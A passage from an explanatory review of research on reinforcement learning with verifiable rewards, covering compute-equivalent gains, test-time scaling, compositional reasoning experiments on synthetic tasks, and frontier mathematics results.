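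InstructGPT looks more like elicitation. OpenAI trained it on about 13,000 demonstrations of following instructions and then on human preferences. This training improved people's ratings of its responses more than making the model 130 times larger did, but scores on many standard language benchmarks improved little or not at all.

### Pricing a gain in training compute

Comparisons like these use pretraining as a yardstick, and Davidson and colleagues turned the idea into a measure. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with the help of some method. If a model without the method would need C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

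CEG = C′ / C.

On GSM8K, PaLM-62B with chain-of-thought prompting did better than PaLM-540B without it. Training a model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Google trained both models on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations for the smaller model and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the larger. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore improved the smaller model's score by more than a roughly ninefold increase in training compute would have.

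When no suitable larger model exists for a direct comparison, Davidson and colleagues estimate the equivalent increase in pretraining compute by interpolation. In one comparison, 200 times as much pretraining raised a mathematics score by 20 percentage points, while checking every step when training the verifier raised it by 8. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, checking every step improved the score as much as 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much pretraining would.

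| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Trained verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked programs | over 22 | 0.04% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
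| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers (mathematics tests) | over 67 | 10% | unchanged |

Chain-of-thought prompting adds almost no outside knowledge and a stronger model's explanations may add a lot, but their gains are about the same size, so this measure of improvement doesn't show where a gain came from.

The estimates of equivalent training compute are also rough. PaLM-540B was trained on too little text for its size, so a better-trained large model would have shrunk the estimated gain from chain of thought, and Davidson and colleagues did find smaller gains with newer models. A very high estimate may only mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on a particular test. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate the gain on MATH from training on cleaned scientific papers combined with voting, they got 1.2 million times the training compute, but they themselves doubt such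 figures.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI, applied the measure to the first models trained for long reasoning. It fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, and used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning-trained successor. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much, although the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value near 10.

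Users can switch extended thinking on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. Epoch AI found that the two contributed roughly equal factors, so a tenfold total gain would come from gains of about 3.2-fold each, multiplied together. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The split also probably overstates the effect of training, because even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

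The gains also varied by subject. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, was among those that showed little. Ten times more pretraining would probably have had a broader effect.

### A small model with more attempts or a larger model

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues gave a small PaLM 2 model extra computation for each question and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once by greedy decoding.

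A fair match depends on how much people will use the model. Pretraining costs X = 6N·D_pre operations and answering questions costs Y = 2N·D_inf, where D_pre and D_inf are the numbers of tokens read in pretraining and generated in use. A model M times larger costs M(X + Y) in total. If the small model has the same total to spend, it can multiply its normal computation per answer by

[M(X + Y) − X] / Y = M + 3(D_pre / D_inf)(M − 1).

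The more people use a model, the less extra compute the saving on pretraining provides for each answer. With M = 14, a model that generates 0.16 tokens for every token of pretraining can use about 258 times its normal compute on each answer. The multiplier falls to 63 at 0.79 tokens and to 16 at 22 tokens.

Snell and colleagues sorted the 500 MATH test problems into five levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the easy and middle levels, giving the small model extra attempts usually worked better than using the larger model, at least when expected use was low. On the hardest levels, or with heavy use, the larger model usually did better. These results fit their expectation that extra computation would help most where a model already has the knowledge it needs.

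Part of this pattern follows from the set-up, because the hardest problems are by definition the ones the small model rarely solves, so more attempts were bound to help less there. The larger model's better performance on these problems is more informative. It suggests that a bigger training run had supplied something the small model couldn't easily reach by sampling and search.

The small model had more than its pretrained weights to draw on, though. Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned it to revise its answers, using wrong attempts followed by right ones, and had trained a separate scorer to guide its search. They also didn't count the 2,048 attempts used to sort the problems toward its compute. The larger model was at a disadvantage too, because it gave only one answer and could have gained from extra attempts.

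Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, turned the question around and asked how to pretrain a model that will get many attempts. They fitted scaling laws to 106 small models, with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. One version predicts the loss, a measure of error that falls as pass@k rises, as

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

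where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. Generating one token takes about 2N operations, so a fixed budget for each answer allows more attempts from a smaller model. The budget for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model pays for 70 attempts by a model with 1 billion.

With that budget included, the best model was much smaller than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends, and it was trained on far more text. Roberts and colleagues then trained such models, which beat conventionally sized ones both before and after fine-tuning. So when attempts take little compute, it is better to train a smaller model on more text. This changes how the training budget is divided but does not replace training with attempts.

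Their formula limits such replacement because, as k grows, only the last term disappears, and the errors due to limited size and limited text remain. However, that limit is an assumption about the shape of the curve, which the fit can't prove. The tests were also simple enough for very small models, and the fits use pass@k, so the recommended sizes may not hold for hard problems without a verifier.

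### The same score with different knowledge

A small model can match a larger model's score without storing as much knowledge, and this is clearest on questions of fact. Davidson and colleagues review Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that Meta fine-tuned to use tools such as a search engine and a calculator. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a test of factual knowledge, for a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20. But fine-tuning had taught Toolformer to look facts up and had stored few of them in its weights, while GPT-3 had to answer from its weights alone. Without the tools, Toolformer would presumably lose much of its advantage.

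Sampling many times can also hide a difference in knowledge between models. Wu and colleagues tested two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Within 8,192 attempts per problem, the smaller model solved 99.6% of MATH-500 and the larger solved 99.8%, so by this measure they were about equally good at mathematics. On 433 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the smaller model found the right answer within 2,048 attempts for 23.3% and the larger for 38.6%. A model can derive many mathematical results from a modest number of rules, but it can't derive an unrelated name or date that it never stored.

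Coverage is only a rough measure of stored facts. The 14-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 27.0% with half as many attempts. It is unlikely to store fewer facts than the 7-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model may have scored higher because its guesses were more varied.

Extra pretraining normally teaches a model more facts, but RLVR showed no sign of doing so. After the first ProRL run, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage of SimpleQA fell from 23.3% to 18.0%, as it gained 3 questions and lost 26. Coverage also fell from 38.6% to 35.6% for AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained by RLVR from the 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the lost questions may have been ones the models had earlier answered by lucky guesses. Epoch AI found that reasoning models scored far above the trend for other models on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the competition. A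 mathematics test alone could therefore make reasoning training look like a much larger pretraining run.

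## Whether reinforcement learning can teach skills the base model lacks

Few laboratories publish their pretraining data, so when a model starts to solve a problem after RLVR, researchers often can't tell whether it had already read thousands like it. Synthetic tasks remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers invent a few operations, give them meaningless names and teach the model each one separately. They can then check whether RLVR enables the model to do something that nobody taught it.

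Suppose f removes repeated neighbouring letters and g adds a reversed copy of a word to its end. Applied to "hello", f gives "helo" and g gives "helloolleh". A model that gets both right may still fail to compute f(g(hello)), which is "heloleh". It may stop after g and answer "helloolleh", or apply the functions in the wrong order and answer "helooleh". To succeed, it has to parse the nested expression, apply g first and then apply f to the result.

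### Training on two functions and testing on more

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran this experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 string functions, including these two. They first showed the model each function's code and collected its correct solutions to problems that used one function. They then removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on those solutions, so that it had to learn to apply a function such as "func_16" when given only its name. Finally, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, rewarding only the correct final string. The tests used a different set of functions from the training pairs, so the model couldn't solve them by memorising pairs.

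| Further training | One function | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | about 90% | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| RL on pairs | – | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

A model that gets single functions right 90% of the time should get pairs right about 81% of the time if its steps are independent. The model that practised single functions got less than 25% of pairs right, so most of its failures came from combining the functions. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to three-function problems. Before the model practised pairs, more than half of its answers ignored the nesting and more than a third misread it. Afterwards, none ignored it, and the most common failure was a mistake within a single function.

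On five-function problems, the gains also grew with more attempts. The trained model led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as it does on many standard benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new abilities partly because they used tasks that the base model could already solve if given many attempts.

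The training even helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For a model that had separately learned the basics of Countdown, practice on string functions, including pairs of them, raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35%. Practice on only single string functions raised it to about 20%, and a model that hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

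RLVR clearly taught the model to do reliably what it had rarely done before, but it's less clear that the model lacked the skill. Llama had surely read a lot of code with nested function calls. The first round of fine-tuning may also have caused some of the failures, because its roughly 116,000 examples all stopped after one function and could have taught the model to do the same. If so, RLVR partly restored an ability that the experiment had suppressed. Giving the original Llama nested problems with the code visible would test this.

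### When separate practice isn't enough

*OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problem solving, found the same weakness in models that had practised skills separately. Reinforcement learning often brought accuracy on each of two skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed problems that required both. The training set contained no such problems, and Yuan and colleagues suggest this explains the failure.

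In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared separate and composed practice. Their tasks involve data structures, which programs use to store information. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], while a composed task requires several changes in a row. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on single-step tasks and another only on composed tasks, for the same number of training steps. Both copies trained on small problems and were then tested on problems up to three times as large.

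Composed practice improved composed tasks and generally preserved or improved single-step performance. The benefit of single-step practice depended on how the steps fitted together:

- When a task repeated one operation, such as insertion, single-step practice helped slightly.
- When a task switched between insertion and deletion, it helped little or not at all. The researchers found the same with OLMo and Llama models.
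- When a task required working out several branches and then merging them, accuracy quickly fell to nearly zero as problems grew, even though the model did the single steps almost perfectly.

The comparison somewhat favors composed practice, because each composed problem contains several operations and so gives the model more practice. But the extra practice can't easily explain the result for branching tasks, where the model had almost nothing left to learn about single steps. He, Li and colleagues point out that in a chain, the model must also work on the results of its own earlier steps, and those results may look unlike anything in single-step practice.

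In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that even practice on composed problems failed when the model had seen no composed examples first. In a composed problem, the answer to one part becomes an input to the next. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11, and replaced the numbers with scrambled symbols. Some copies saw two-part examples during fine-tuning, while others saw only single problems. All then practised problems with three to five parts by reinforcement learning. The copies that had seen two-part examples improved a lot, and the others didn't improve at all.

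Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but doesn't teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. The results may differ because training started at different levels of difficulty. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model already solved some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with at least three parts, which a model not trained on composed examples may almost never have solved.

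Suppose a model solves two-part problems in 10% of attempts and three-part problems in 0.1%. Then 57% of groups of eight rollouts on two-part problems would include at least one success for GRPO to reinforce, but only 0.8% of groups on three-part problems would. Researchers could test this explanation by starting with two-part problems when training the copies that had no composed examples. Model size may matter too, since the Llama model had more than five times as many parameters.

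Composed practice also works with ordinary problems joined together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% on three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion, the scores were 78% and 58%. These models could already solve many three-part problems, so the results show that training made composition more reliable, not that it taught a missing skill.

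### New arrangements in Countdown

A longer chain may only require a model to repeat a familiar procedure more often. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested the ability to handle longer chains separately from the ability to arrange familiar steps in a new way. They chose the arithmetic task Countdown because a program can extract the arrangement directly from the solution. For example, 8/2 + 5 and 9/3 + 1 both follow the pattern A/B + C.

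After GRPO training on puzzles with three or four numbers, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 94% of puzzles with four numbers, 68% with five and 41% with six, given up to 32 attempts at each. The 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on the larger puzzles, solving 75% with five numbers and 45% with six.

Park, Kaur and Arora tested new arrangements by removing A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. The small model learned to use these patterns anyway, starting with the three-number version. Its base model could already write such expressions, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. RLVR therefore seems to have taught the model when to use the patterns, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' results.

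Some arrangements remained difficult, such as A/(B − C/D), where the model has to write "A divided by" before the more complicated part. When the small model used division patterns with one number before the division sign and three after it, its answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 88% for patterns with two numbers on each side. Models trained on written solutions learned the patterns in a different order, so the difficulty depends partly on the training method.

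### How reliable steps multiply

As in the earlier five-step example, RLVR can make a long solution possible just by making each step more reliable. If a solution needs ten independent steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole solution succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. Raising each step's success rate to 95% raises the whole solution's to about 60%.

| Steps in the solution | Success at 60% per step | Attempts needed for an even chance | Success at 95% per step |
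|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 115 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 19,000 | 36% |
| 30 | 0.00002% | 3.1 million | 21% |

Each step improves by the same amount in every row. But with a limit of 1,000 attempts, that improvement counts as elicitation for a ten-step solution and as a new ability for a 20- or 30-step one. The trained model can produce a 30-step proof that the old one practically couldn't. Its weights needn't contain any new kind of step, though, so it is more accurate to say that the model became more reliable than that it learned a new skill.

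Wang and colleagues tested this account in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented algebraic systems. In one, each element consists of three letters, and the model adds two elements position by position, counting A as 0. Adding B,B,B to A,B,C gives B,C,D. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations and tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

The starting models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. RLVR made 22.6% of those problems solvable at least one time in eight. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems rose from zero to about 60%, far too much to be luck. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted fairly well how often it solved the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

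Single-step practice worked much better here than in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by He, Li and colleagues. One likely reason is that the expressions resemble long sums, which a model can evaluate by repeating one operation from left to right. Another is that the models started with rewards close to zero on single operations, leaving a lot of room to improve. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format. By contrast, the model in the branching tasks was already good at single steps and needed to learn how to coordinate them.

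The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well, while Qwen mostly avoided this. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to the training objective, which rewards average performance and so can weaken a few skills while improving many others.

### When a final-answer reward can teach a composition

A model that chooses the wrong steps won't benefit from carrying them out more reliably. In the simplified model of Barzilai and colleagues, training reinforces choices that raise the chance of final success. How quickly a language model can learn a composition of steps therefore depends on whether a partly correct plan succeeds more often than a completely wrong one.

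Suppose a solution requires ten choices between two options. If all ten are right, the model always succeeds. Otherwise it has to guess and succeeds half the time. If the other nine choices are random, getting the first one right raises the chance of success only from 50% to 50.1%. Distinguishing a difference that small from random variation would take about a million rollouts. If the solution required only two choices, getting the first one right would raise the chance to 75%, and a few dozen rollouts could reveal the difference.

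This helps explain why reinforcement learning worked when it began with pairs of functions and may have failed when it began with three to five parts. Barzilai and colleagues also show that problems can take exponentially long to learn when partial progress brings no advantage. But their model learns the choice at each position separately, so it can't explain why practising pairs of functions helped Llama with chains of four.

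### Problems that the starting model never solved

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. They used an artificial language with 20 letters and rules for expanding each letter into a longer string. If b can expand to dff, then dff can contract back to b. During pretraining, the model saw only steps that applied one rule at a time. The researchers then used RLVR to train it on long strings, rewarding it for contracting each one to the correct single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time would exceed that limit.

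The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, the model could solve some of them within 16 attempts because it had learned shortcuts. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, for example, then bae can contract directly to a. The pretraining data contained no such steps, and the reward did not check whether a step was valid. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, and found that RLVR increasingly favored valid shortcuts over invalid ones. The model also reused its shortcuts on other problems, so they weren't just one-off lucky guesses.

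Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts improved the model faster at first but soon levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt can contain a faulty step, and fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole attempt, including that step. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it can make a faulty step less common if the step appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. This difference may also explain why fine-tuning did so badly on Yuan and colleagues' pairs of functions.

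This is some of the best evidence that RLVR can produce a way of solving problems that a base model didn't have in practice. But the 256-token limit made the shortcuts necessary. With more tokens, the base model might have solved some of the hardest problems one rule at a time. So the experiment shows that the model learned new, compressed steps, but not that it couldn't have found the solutions without them.

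Abdulsalam and colleagues then tried a similar task with Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned it to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time, using unfamiliar symbols for the gates. On circuits too large to simplify this way within the token limit, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of 40 circuits at the easiest of four difficulty levels, and 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the successively harder levels.

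Qwen also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, although training had never shown or required this shortcut. The replacement is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false, and Qwen used it correctly on seven of nine circuits. But Qwen had probably seen this rule in pretraining, and it may have recognised the familiar gates behind the new symbols.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tries to bring unsolved mathematics problems within reach with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, the researchers found ten problems that the model solved only after many tries and ten that it just failed to solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to those 20 problems and then ran GRPO on a larger set. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it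 by 0.5 points.

The gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the method also used the teacher's solutions. The starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt, whereas Qwen3-8B-Base scored 76.0% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so some of the gain may have come from better formatting or shorter answers. The paper counts 226 newly solved problems among 538 that the base models had failed, but for three of the five models, the number of failures doesn't match the reported scores.

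Some curricula don't need a teacher. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that initially succeeded in about 2% of its attempts at simple simulated robot tasks and 0.4% at longer ones. The researchers trained it on the simple tasks first, then added the longer ones. Next they added two tasks from another set, in which the original model had almost never succeeded at most tasks. This curriculum depends on practice at one task raising the success rate on others, much as practice on short sums prepared STaR for longer ones.

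### What earlier training has to supply

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment shows that the benefits of RLVR can depend closely on earlier training. Half of their arithmetic problems give a starting number and ask for the result of a series of operations, and the other half give the result and ask for the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned one group of models on solutions that work forward from the start, another on solutions that work backward from the end, and a third on a mixture. They then used reinforcement learning to train all three groups on longer problems, with six to nine operations. The table gives each group's accuracy on problems of that length.

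| Solutions seen in fine-tuning | Finding the result, before RL | After RL | Finding the start, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

Reinforcement learning made the backward method much more reliable, and it taught models that knew both methods which to use for each kind of problem. But models that knew only one method did not discover the other. Their scores of around 11% are hardly better than chance, since there are 11 possible answers. Many of the rewards on those problems probably went to lucky guesses, which would have given the models little useful information.

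The difficulty of the practice problems also mattered. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead used problems with two to five operations, the same length as in fine-tuning, the models that knew one method became slightly worse at the longer problems. The models that knew both still improved, from 47% to 60% overall, mainly because they got better at choosing between the two methods.

The order of pretraining data can matter more than the amount. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one contraction followed another in their pretraining text. Models that had seen longer runs of contractions developed shortcuts earlier and used them more during RLVR. The benefit disappeared when the text contained just as many contractions but they were more widely scattered. The model apparently needed practice carrying out several steps in a row before it could learn to compress them.

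In a 2025 study, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue also controlled what their models saw in pretraining. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that RLVR in this study strengthened reasoning, and that the gains carried over to harder problems, when the RLVR training problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. This fits the other results, because problems at the edge of a model's ability still produce some successes to learn from and leave room to improve.

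### Frontier mathematics

The strongest AI systems now solve much harder problems than those in these experiments. As the technology outlet QbitAI reported, the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, reached 97.6% in September 2026. It had been about 5% in July 2025. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

A result can be new to mathematics even if reinforcement learning taught the model no new kind of reasoning. A model that solves an open problem can't have recalled a finished proof from pretraining, because none existed, but it may have built the proof from methods it already knew. Without changing any weights, tree search found solutions to Game of 24 puzzles that GPT-4 hardly ever reached in a single attempt. Small gains in reliability also matter most in long proofs, because success depends on every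 necessary step.

The rise in FrontierMath scores doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because the scores come from different models, which may also differ in size, pretraining data, access to tools and computation used per problem.

A laboratory could separate these causes by testing the same model just before and just after reinforcement learning. It would give both versions the same problems, tools and total computation, and use a proof checker to identify successful attempts. If the earlier version also found the proofs, reinforcement learning would mainly have reduced the computation needed to find them. If it didn't, researchers would still have to examine the successful proofs to see whether the later version used new methods or just made fewer mistakes.

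The choice of base model would matter even then. If its pretraining data included solutions written by earlier reasoning models, it might already have learned some of what reinforcement learning had taught those models.
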